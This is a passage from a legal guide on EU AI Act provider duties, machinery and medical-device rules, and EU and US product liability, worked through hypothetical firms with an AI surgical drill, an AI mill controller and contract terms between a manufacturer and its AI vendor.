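Article 25(3) covers M's drill. A manufacturer counts as the provider of a high-risk safety component if the AI goes on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name. The same applies if the AI goes into service later under that name, for example as a software update for drills that hospitals already own. This holds even if M neither trained the model nor saw its training data.

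This rule applies only to products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I of the Act, which include the Medical Device Regulation but no longer the Machinery Regulation.

Article 16 of the consolidated Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, then gives M twelve duties. Many resemble its duties as the drill's manufacturer, but others are new to a company that used to make only metal parts. M has to keep any automatic AI logs under its control, and show that the AI itself meets requirements such as those on data quality and accuracy.

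Besides overseeing the AI, the hospital must follow M's instructions, monitor how the drill works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If a serious incident occurs, it must tell M first and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. M should therefore give the hospital a contact who can read a log.

### What a supplier must provide

V has two sets of duties to companies that build on its AI, and it matters which one applies.

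If another company becomes the provider by rebranding, modifying or repurposing V's system, V stops being the provider of that particular system. Article 25(2) still requires V to cooperate. The Omnibus made this duty more specific, so V must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing. V can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company in M's position should check V's terms for that statement before it writes any code.

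Article 25(4) covers suppliers of parts, models and services, so it applies to V's model in the drill. M and V must agree in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other help V will provide so that M can comply. A supplier can't disclaim this duty in its terms, although it can refuse to sell to M. Both duties allow for the protection of trade secrets, so V may be able to show M test results without handing over the training data.

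In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to the companies behind general-purpose models and to punish breaches. The final law allows fines for breaching either paragraph and makes clear that the exemption for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models.

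That last rule may be hard to follow. If M downloads an open model for its drill, the developer may not know that M exists, and it has little reason to sign an agreement with one of thousands of users. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers. A standard agreement that developers could attach to a model would help.

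### Two meanings of "substantial modification"

Under both the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation, a company that makes a "substantial modification" can take over responsibility for what it changed, but the two laws define the term differently. The table compares the Act's definition, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, with Articles 3(16) and 18 of the Machinery Regulation.

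| Question | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes are exempt? | Those the provider planned for in its initial conformity assessment | Those the manufacturer foresaw or planned |
| What must the change do? | Affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter the assessed purpose | Create a hazard or increase a risk, so that the machine needs certain extra protection |
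| Does it have to make anything more dangerous? | No | Yes |
| Who is responsible afterwards? | Whoever made the change, in place of the original provider | Whoever made the change, for the machinery it affects |

The extra protection in the Machinery Regulation must be either guards or protective devices that require a change to the machine's existing safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong. A new hazard that S can remove with a simple fixed cover would therefore not count.

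Under the AI Act, even an improvement can be a substantial modification. Schnurr describes a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model underneath a high-risk system with a newer one, which changes the system's accuracy considerably. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates. Providers can therefore describe future changes broadly and do more work at the start, or describe them narrowly and face a new assessment sooner.

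### An AI controller on an old mill

Suppose S owns a mill from 2004 and wants to fit an AI controller from V. Once the Machinery Regulation applies, S has to ask whether fitting the controller would be a substantial modification, which would make S the mill's manufacturer. The definition of substantial modification has no exception for old machines, but it excludes changes the original builder planned for. S should therefore first ask the builder whether it planned for such an upgrade. If it didn't, the answer depends on what the controller can do.

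A controller that only slows the cut when the cutter is overloaded probably changes nothing. It can't exceed the speeds in the machine program, so it adds no obvious hazard.

Suppose the controller can also raise the spindle speed from 8,000 to 12,000 turns a minute. If a cutter breaks, a fragment can leave 1.5 times as fast and hit the window with 2.25 times the energy (1.5²). If the old window can't stop it, S needs a stronger one. S could argue that this doesn't affect the mill's safety controls, while an inspector could argue that the window is part of the machine's mechanical strength. The text allows both readings. S can avoid the argument by fixing the controller's limit at 8,000.

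The result is much clearer if the mill has no enclosure and the controller starts each new cycle by itself. An operator brushing away chips could lose a finger, so S needs a light curtain connected to the controls that stop the mill. The automatic start creates a new hazard that requires a protective device and a change to the safety controls, so S becomes the manufacturer. S would still be the manufacturer if it left out the light curtain, because the definition depends on what protection the change requires, whether or not S installs it.

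S would then have the same duties for the mill as for a robot loader it built for its own use. If the mill is part of a production line, S takes on these duties only for the machines whose safety the change affects. A hobbyist who makes the same change to a mill at home is exempt.

For an ordinary mill, S may carry out the conformity assessment itself, though it may struggle without the builder's drawings from 2004. If S builds its own safety system with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, such as a camera that keeps learning to recognise hands, an outside body must assess that system, but only that system. If S buys such a camera as a separate safety component, the camera's manufacturer must have it assessed. S still has to show that the camera works on this mill, where coolant may splash the lens. A conventional light curtain would probably be cheaper than a learning camera.

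The regulation also affects how S handles later updates. A machine must be able to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to that software. Its log must record uploaded versions of safety software and keep each entry for five years. If V's model runs on a remote server and V changes it without notice, the mill's own log may not record the change.

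### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the only parts of the Act that apply directly are the rule that classifies AI as high-risk, a provision on real-world testing, and some transitional and final provisions. On a literal reading, S therefore doesn't have to support its staff's AI literacy for the hand-detecting camera, although it does for an office chatbot.

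The European Commission will set the replacement rules for machinery in delegated acts, using powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council. The rules must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

Article 25 isn't on that list. M will be able to cite a legal duty to agree on such help when it asks V for test results on the drill's model, but B may have only its contract with V to rely on when it asks about the mill's camera, even after August 2028.

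| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because laws such as the Medical Device Regulation give equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products such as medical devices, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by then |

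#### Medical devices

Medical devices stay in Section A, so M's drill will have to meet both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. M can do this through one conformity assessment, because the notified body that assesses the drill also checks it against the AI Act. That body needs the right expertise and must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission's decision on overlapping rules could later remove some of M's duties, possibly including parts of Article 25.

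If M lawfully sells the first drill of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. This exemption spares M from reassessing an established product, but it also gives M a reason to keep an old version of V's AI when a better one is available, because a significant update would make all the high-risk rules apply at once.

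### The argument over machinery

The official reason for moving machinery is that the two laws might overlap. B's camera would have fallen under one law on safe machines and another on reliable AI, and B might have used many of the same tests for both. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) summarises the aim as "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety". Members approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

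The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects. In Social Europe, its representatives Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the AI fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. Because there is no record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

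Ståhl and Romani say the change followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They point out that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The Omnibus's introduction supports this point by listing provisions that let companies combine risk and quality management under both laws. So B would have saved less than the phrase "overlapping rules" suggests, though a single set of requirements written for machines could still be easier to follow.

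The unions also complain that workers will lack AI-specific protection until August 2028. This complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices to the same date, so machinery loses no extra time if the Commission meets its deadline. The Machinery Regulation also has some AI rules already. It limits self-evolving control systems and requires outside assessment of certain safety functions. But these rules may not cover a model that stays fixed after training, and they do not set standards for training data.

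A late delegated act is a more serious risk, because machinery alone would then have a gap. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to such an act and can extend this by another two. To allow for all four months, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028. B would want the act much earlier, since it can't redesign a mill in four months.

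The unions' best argument is about the content of the new rules. Until machinery has its own AI standards, B can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. As Ståhl and Romani argue, a standard can explain how to meet a requirement but can't create one that the law leaves out. The Commission has to carry over the "relevant" requirements, so it has some freedom to decide which those are. The forklift case looks fairly safe, because the new rules must reflect the Act's article on logs, but it's still unclear whether they will require enough detail to explain a failure.

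### What M needs from V in writing

M will need some of the same promises whether or not Article 25 requires them, because it can't judge V's model from the outside.

#### Limits of use

V should state the conditions in which the model works. For the drill, these are the bone types, bit sizes and range of speeds that V tested. "For orthopaedic use" is too vague, because it could include a child's soft bone or a dense adult shin. M should turn these limits into settings where it can. If V tested bits of 2 to 4.5 mm, the drill can switch the AI off and warn the surgeon when someone fits a 6 mm bit.

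M's advertising also matters because the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its sales material. A brochure that shows the drill in a children's hospital could override a limit on use in the instructions.

#### Test evidence

A single accuracy figure can hide poor results in the cases M cares about most. Suppose V reports that its model stopped the bit in time in 990 of 1,000 tests, or 99%. The model succeeded in 948 of 950 tests on healthy bone, but in only 42 of 50 tests, or 84%, on bone weakened by osteoporosis. People with weak bones are especially likely to need a plate, so M should ask for results by type of bone, a description of each failure, and enough access to run its own tests.

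#### Notice of updates

An update that improves V's model can make M's drill perform worse. Suppose the model gives a score from 0 to 1 for how close the bit is to breaking through, and the drill stops at 0.80. V releases a version that makes fewer mistakes but gives less extreme scores, so a bit about to break through now gets 0.75. The drill no longer stops at that point, even though V's tests show an improvement.

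Schnurr describes a similar chain in a hospital. One system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The vendor of the first system improves the estimates for elderly patients through an update it had planned for in its assessment. The alarms may then become less reliable, even though the alarm system itself has not changed.

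M therefore needs notice before an update, a description of what has changed and time to repeat its own tests. If M replays 300 recorded breakthroughs and the drill stops in time in all of them, M can be 95% confident that the failure rate in such cases is below 1%, by the same calculation it used for its test plates. The recordings have to include weak bone, or the result will be as misleading as V's 99%.

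V should also want a contract that lets only M release updates. If V sends a substantial modification straight to drills in hospitals, a literal reading of Article 25 could make V the provider, because V is the third party that made the change. M's name would still be on the drill, so the authorities might pursue both companies.

#### The right to freeze a version

If the model runs inside the drill, M can keep a version by not replacing it. If it runs on V's servers, V has to keep the old version available, and M should agree with V on how long. Eighteen months might be enough to test a replacement, have the notified body review it if necessary, and update the drills. V should also attach a version number to every answer so that M's records show which version produced it.

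A frozen model keeps its known faults and security holes, so freezing isn't always the safe choice for M. The contract should require V to report dangerous faults immediately, including those other customers discover. The AI Act alone doesn't ensure this reporting. Before the Omnibus, the think tank CERRE (2025) noted that the Act didn't require providers of most general-purpose models to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on them. The Omnibus made the written agreement under Article 25(4) more important, but M and V still have to include incident reporting in it.

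M also needs a way to respond to such a report before it has a tested replacement. The simplest is a drill that works without the AI and clearly signals that the automatic stop is off. Surgeons have long drilled bone by feel, although those who have used only M's drill may be out of practice.

A small company may not get all these terms from a large vendor. M could then choose a less capable model that it can store and run itself. M would control the version but have to do more of the testing. If V won't reveal the model's limits and M can't find them through its own tests, M should leave the AI out of the drill.

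## Who pays when an AI-assisted product injures someone?

The company whose name is on the product usually pays first. In the European Union, an injured person can often claim the whole loss from any one of several companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. Their contracts can decide whether M or V ends up paying for a cracked bone plate, but can't reduce what the patient receives.

Courts can also consider claims against companies other than the one regulators hold responsible. A patient may be able to sue S for making M's plates, even though S isn't their legal manufacturer under the Medical Device Regulation.

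### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It makes companies pay for injuries from defective products even if the companies were careful. It covers products first sold or put into service in the European Union after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. A plate that M sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it breaks in 2030.

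A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. According to a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, twelve other countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany, one of the twelve, passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. At least four countries therefore have the new rules in law, and possibly more, since Slovakia and the Netherlands also expected to adopt theirs in the autumn.

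If a country misses the deadline, a patient there can't simply rely on the directive against M, because a directive binds governments rather than companies. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A patient who still loses out may have a claim against the government for missing the deadline.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. A warning doesn't stop an otherwise defective product from being defective. If M sells a plate for broken shins and the leaflet warns that walking may snap it, the plate is still defective.

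The directive gives only people a right to compensation, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private data, and damage to property they don't use exclusively for work. S therefore can't use it to recover the cost of a crashed spindle. A health insurer that has paid for a patient's treatment can take over that part of the patient's claim. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

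### Which companies count as makers

The European Union's directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on M's computer or on V's server, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It also covers digital manufacturing files, which contain the information needed to make an object by controlling a machine automatically. Its introduction lists drills, lathes, mills and 3D printers as examples of such machines. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. If M builds such software into its surgical drill, M is liable for the software's defects and the developers are not.

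A component maker shares liability if its component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. V's model in M's drill is a component. If the model runs on V's server and the drill's automatic stop can't work without it, that online service counts as a component too.

V can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the drill's design or from M's instructions. Suppose V tells M to stop the drill when the model's score reaches 0.70, and M chooses 0.80 to avoid unnecessary stops. If the drill then goes through the bone, V has a good defence.

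The directive's definition of a manufacturer is wider than the regulatory one. It includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces" a product, which fits S's work on the plates well. It also includes those who make a product for their own use, such as a hospital that prints implants. The in-house exemption doesn't protect the hospital from a claim by a patient whose implant breaks.

The European Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital had flushed a donor kidney with a defective fluid made in another public hospital's pharmacy, and the kidney became unusable. The hospitals' owner argued that it had never put the fluid on the market and that taxpayers funded the treatment. The court rejected both arguments.

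### What the injured person has to prove

The patient has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. This can be difficult when M holds all the design records, so Article 9 lets a court order M to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. M may also have to compile its records into a new document that the court can follow, though countries differ on this. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order such documents, while Finland's limits disclosure to existing evidence.

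M can disclose only the evidence it has, and the directive leaves disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit to national law. If only V has a record of how its tool set the plate's thickness, the patient has a practical reason to sue V as well.

A court must presume that a product is defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury
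- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes in someone's hand

If the patient has established a defect and such defects typically cause such injuries, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that whatever is to be presumed is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to qualify for this second kind of presumption. M can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

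This help matters more for the drill than for the plate. An engineer can measure a broken plate and calculate the stress in it without knowing anything about V's tool, but examining the drill may not reveal why the model failed to stop it on a particular morning.

M has a defence if it can show that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, unless the defect came from software, updates or a lack of safety updates still under M's control. In most countries, though not in Finland, M also has a defence if it can show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so M can't rely on its own engineer's failure to understand V's tool.

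The patient has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the sale. If M sells a plate on 1 March 2027 and it cracks in December 2036, the patient has less than three months to sue. The ten-year limit becomes 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Does an AI-written machine program make its vendor liable?

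The directive allows two readings, and no court has yet ruled on it. Nicolas (2026) expects in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that courts will have to work out when software errors lead to compensation.

On the reading that makes V liable, a machine program is a digital manufacturing file because it exists to control a mill. In a presentation on the German bill, BVMed (2026), Germany's medical-device association, lists templates for milling machines among the files covered. On this reading, V "produced" the program because V's tool generated it, and V also supplied it commercially. It shouldn't matter that a model wrote the program, since V would be liable if its own programmer had written the same lines.

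The other reading is that M produced the program and V only sold M a tool. M's engineer set the loads, asked for the program, changed it and approved it. A company that sells word-processing software doesn't become the author of its customers' letters. V might also argue that the output is information, which the directive excludes. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

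The information argument is weak for a machine program, because the directive expressly includes files that control mills. It is much stronger for advice, since a chat reply from V's tool recommending an 8 mm drill to an engineer looks more like the newspaper column. The argument about who produced the program is harder to settle and probably depends on how M obtained the program.

| How M gets the program | Who most likely produced it |
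|---|---|
| V's engineers use the tool and send M a finished program | V |
| V's server generates the program at M's request | Unclear, because V's system wrote it but M set the task |
| M runs the tool on its own computer and edits the result | M |

V may be liable even in the last case, because the tool itself is a product. The patient would have to show that the tool was defective, and one bad program may not be enough. A tool whose output engineers are supposed to check can make some mistakes and still be as safe as the public has a right to expect. A defect would be much easier to show if the tool always ignored the loads from walking.

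Under Article 13, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce the liability of a company whose product was defective. This weakens the defence V will raise, that M should have caught the error. A product must also be safe enough for foreseeable misuse, including a user's lack of concentration, and the experiments on automation bias make it hard for V to claim that careless checking was unforeseeable.

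V is probably liable for systematic faults in its tool and for finished programs it delivers, but not for every bad draft a customer approves. A court could reasonably extend that liability when V's server writes the whole program and V advertises that no expert is needed.

If M sends the program to S, M has also supplied a manufacturing file. M could therefore be liable if the program causes a crash that injures S's operator, even though M did not operate the mill.

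### A cracked plate and a loss of €200,000

Suppose V's tool thins a shin plate from 4 mm to 3 mm, and M's engineer approves the change. S mills the plate exactly as drawn, and M sells it in 2027. The plate cracks while the patient is walking. The second operation, lost earnings, and pain and suffering come to €200,000, and national law allows compensation for all of it.

M's design file is good evidence of a defect, because it shows that the change greatly increased the stress and that nobody tested the plate under walking loads. M might reply that the plate cracked because the bone never healed. Even a well-designed plate can eventually crack if it carries the load for too long. But cracking is a typical result of a plate that is too thin, so once the patient proves the defect, M has to show that something else caused the crack.

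| Company | Can the patient sue it under the directive? | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| M | Yes | None is obvious |
| V | Perhaps, if its tool or the file it supplied was defective | M produced the design and was supposed to check it |
| S | Probably, because it made the plate | It followed M's design |
| Titanium supplier | Only if the titanium was defective | The metal met the specification |
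| Hospital | Not for simply using M's plate | It neither made nor changed the plate |

S is more exposed to liability than it may realise, because only component makers can use the defence of having followed another company's design, and S made the complete plate. A court might treat the milled plate as a component if M still has to clean, sterilise and package it, but S shouldn't rely on that. S should ask M for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover S's loss if a patient sues over the design.

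The patient can also sue the surgeon or hospital for negligence under national law, for example if the surgeon chose a plate meant for forearms. M would still owe the patient the full amount for its defective plate.

#### Dividing the bill

If M and V are both liable, they are jointly liable, so the patient can collect the full €200,000 from either of them, but only once. If M pays, it can then recover V's share from V, which is called recourse.

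National law determines how M and V share liability. Under the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), their shares depend on the circumstances, especially on who mainly caused the damage. For example, a judge might assign 70% to M, which set the loads and approved the plate, and 30% to V, whose tool had a systematic fault. The contract between M and V can change this split.

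| Term in the contract | M finally pays | V finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | €140,000 | €60,000 |
| V's liability to M cannot exceed one year's licence fee of €12,000 | €188,000 | €12,000 |
| M gives up all recourse against V | €200,000 | €0 |
| V indemnifies M in full for errors by the tool | €0 | €200,000 |

The table assumes that the terms are valid, that M paid the patient and that V is solvent. If V is insolvent, M bears the full €200,000 whatever the contract provides. If M is insolvent, V may have to pay the full amount even though its share was only 30%, which makes a well-funded vendor an attractive defendant.

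It can also matter whom the patient sues first. Suppose the patient collects €200,000 from V. V can recover M's 70%, or €140,000, leaving V with €60,000 to bear. The €12,000 cap limits what M can claim from V, but doesn't necessarily entitle V to recover the €48,000 above the cap from M. V would also need an indemnity from M.

Courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms. German judges review standard terms even in contracts between companies, and often strike down broad exclusions of liability that the parties have not negotiated individually. M and V should therefore discuss the cap openly instead of leaving it in terms that M's engineer accepts with a click.

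Under the directive, M can't seek recourse against a small company whose software it built into its drill if it agreed by contract not to. This rule is meant to help small companies innovate. It wouldn't apply to the tool that designed the plate, because M didn't build that tool into anything. Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts leave the rule out, and that the German government considers its ordinary contract law sufficient.

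### When a hospital changes a product

A company or hospital that substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's agreement, and then supplies it or puts it into use, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Suppose surgeons complain that M's drill stops too early, so a hospital technician raises the stopping score from 0.80 to 0.90. The drill then stops too late and damages a nerve. The patient can claim against the hospital without proving that the technician was careless.

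The directive takes its test for a substantial modification from product safety law where that law has one. This is less helpful for medical devices because, as Ampovska points out in *From user to manufacturer*, the Medical Device Regulation has no single definition of the term. It sets a low threshold, giving a manufacturer's duties to anyone whose change *may* affect compliance.

If a court decides that this isn't a test of substantial modification, it will use the directive's own test. That test requires the change to alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee, and also to create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. The new stopping score meets both tests. A different brand of battery might meet only the less demanding one, so the choice of test could decide whether the hospital pays.

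Ampovska sees this liability as a way to move risk to whoever has most control over the AI's final safety settings. That seems fair for the stopping score, but M may still share the blame. If M could easily have locked the setting and a hospital was likely to change it, the patient can argue that the drill was defective when M sold it.

The hospital can defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part it didn't affect. If the drill's original handle comes off during an operation, the new stopping score is irrelevant.

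### How American law differs

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law and covers three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a plate that S mills to 2.5 mm by mistake. The patient doesn't have to prove that S was careless. A design defect affects every plate, and many states require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. M's old 4 mm plate would be strong evidence that such a design existed. The third kind of defect is inadequate instructions or warnings.

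M may argue that federal device law blocks the patient's claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted this argument for a device that had received the FDA's full premarket approval. The FDA clears most bone plates through a simpler process, comparing them with a device already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a device cleared that way.

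#### The component supplier's defence

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and that integration made the product defective. A vendor, V, that sells M a standard model for M's drill is fairly safe from liability if the model works as described. If V's engineers spend three months helping M tune the model, V loses much of that protection.

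A 1998 federal law further protects companies that supply raw materials and component parts for implants. Congress passed it to stop suppliers from leaving the implant market for fear of lawsuits. The titanium supplier can usually have a claim dismissed if the metal met the contract's specifications. V's design tool is neither a raw material nor a part of the plate, so the law probably doesn't protect V.

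#### Is an AI tool a product?

American courts have no general rule on whether software is a product. Several have treated aeronautical charts as products after pilots relied on faulty ones. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to do the same for a mushroom guide after readers who relied on it needed liver transplants. The court compared a chart to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use a compass. A machine program is more like the chart, because people use it as a tool and not for its ideas.

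In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling by one trial court, so it doesn't settle whether similar claims could proceed over a design tool.

If V's tool is not a product, the patient has to prove negligence. Evidence that V knew its tool ignored walking loads and kept selling it without a warning would help. An unexplained bad result would probably not be enough.

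The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. A company that uses an AI system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless it passes by January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Until such a law passes, V's position will depend largely on the state in which the patient sues.

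### An operator hurt by an unexpected start

Suppose B sells S a mill in 2027, and S connects it to a scheduling agent from V. An operator opens the mill's door to clear chips. The agent sends a start command, the mill runs with the door open, and the operator loses two fingers. The loss is €120,000.

In much of Europe, accident insurance pays first. If it covers €80,000 of the operator's €120,000 loss, the operator can claim the remaining €40,000 from B or V, and the insurer can usually try to recover its €80,000 from them.

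B is in a difficult position because a mill that starts with its door open breaks the Machinery Regulation's mandatory rule on interlocked guards, so the court presumes that the mill is defective. S should perhaps have made the operator lock the power off, but this doesn't reduce what B owes the operator. The operator's own negligence can reduce it.

B's best defence would be that S disabled the interlock after delivery. If S did, the next questions would be how easy the interlock was to bypass and whether the change was substantial enough to make S the manufacturer.

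V is liable if the agent was defective, for example because it ignored a signal that the door was open. B shares liability for the agent only if B supplied it or agreed to its connection. Merely giving the mill a network port doesn't count as agreement.

#### Suing the employer

In Germany, the operator normally can't sue S for the injury. Statutory accident insurance replaces that claim unless S caused the accident intentionally.

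The outcome is less clear if S is also the mill's manufacturer, perhaps because it fitted its own AI controller. The directive forbids national laws that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, which suggests the operator could sue. But its introduction leaves social security and insurance schemes unchanged, which suggests the German system can continue. A court will probably have to decide which reading is correct.

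Under American workers' compensation, an injured operator receives medical costs and typically about two thirds of lost wages without proving fault, and in return can't sue the employer for negligence. An operator who earned $1,200 a week would get roughly $800 and nothing for pain. This gives injured workers a strong reason to sue the machine's builder or the AI vendor, since those claims can cover the whole loss.

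Most states make an exception for intentional harm. California also lets workers sue an employer who knowingly removed or failed to install a guard on a power press, when the employer knew that this would probably lead to serious injury.

#### Why a disclaimer doesn't bind the operator

Suppose B's contract with S excludes all liability for injuries caused by connected software. The operator never agreed to that contract, so B and S can't use it to waive the operator's rights. Article 15 also makes any such exclusion ineffective against the injured person, even one the operator signed. The Restatement treats disclaimers for injuries from new products the same way.

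The clause can still move the cost between the companies. If S promised to indemnify B, B pays the operator and then claims the money back from S. Such a promise is especially valuable in the United States, where many states otherwise protect an employer from having to contribute. S could therefore lose the protection of workers' compensation by signing a purchase contract that contains this promise, even if nobody in the workshop has read it.

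### When an operator or manager is personally exposed

An engineer doesn't become a manufacturer by designing a plate as M's employee. But a self-employed designer who sells M a finished design file may well be one, and should have insurance.

An injured patient can often sue the engineer personally for negligence, but rarely has a reason to, because M has more money and probably insurance. German courts also limit how much of the loss M can recover from the engineer. M bears the loss if the engineer was only slightly careless, the two share it in cases of ordinary negligence, and the engineer usually bears most or all of it after gross negligence.

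German law and most American states protect someone who injures a colleague from a lawsuit unless they acted intentionally. In Germany, the accident insurer can still recover its costs from someone who was grossly negligent, meaning they ignored a danger obvious to anyone. It could recover them from a manager who orders operators to tape down a door switch to save time, or from an operator who sees a colleague step behind a machine and starts it anyway. An operator who follows S's procedure and misses a wrong clamp position faces much less legal risk, even if they become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

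Insurance and indemnities don't prevent a criminal prosecution. In Germany, negligently injuring someone is punishable by up to three years in prison. In the United States, an employer who wilfully breaks a federal safety standard and causes a worker's death by doing so faces up to six months in prison for a first offence.

American managers at medical device companies face a stricter rule. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a manager with the authority to prevent a violation of federal food and drug law can be guilty without taking part in it. The same law covers devices. In 2011, courts sent four executives of the bone-implant maker Synthes to prison for five to nine months under this rule, after the company promoted a bone cement for unauthorised spinal surgery and patients died.

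This exposes M's quality manager because the job includes the power to refuse a batch. A manager can answer the charge by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation, so if M's directors overrule a refusal and ship the plates, the quality manager should keep a dated copy of the refusal.
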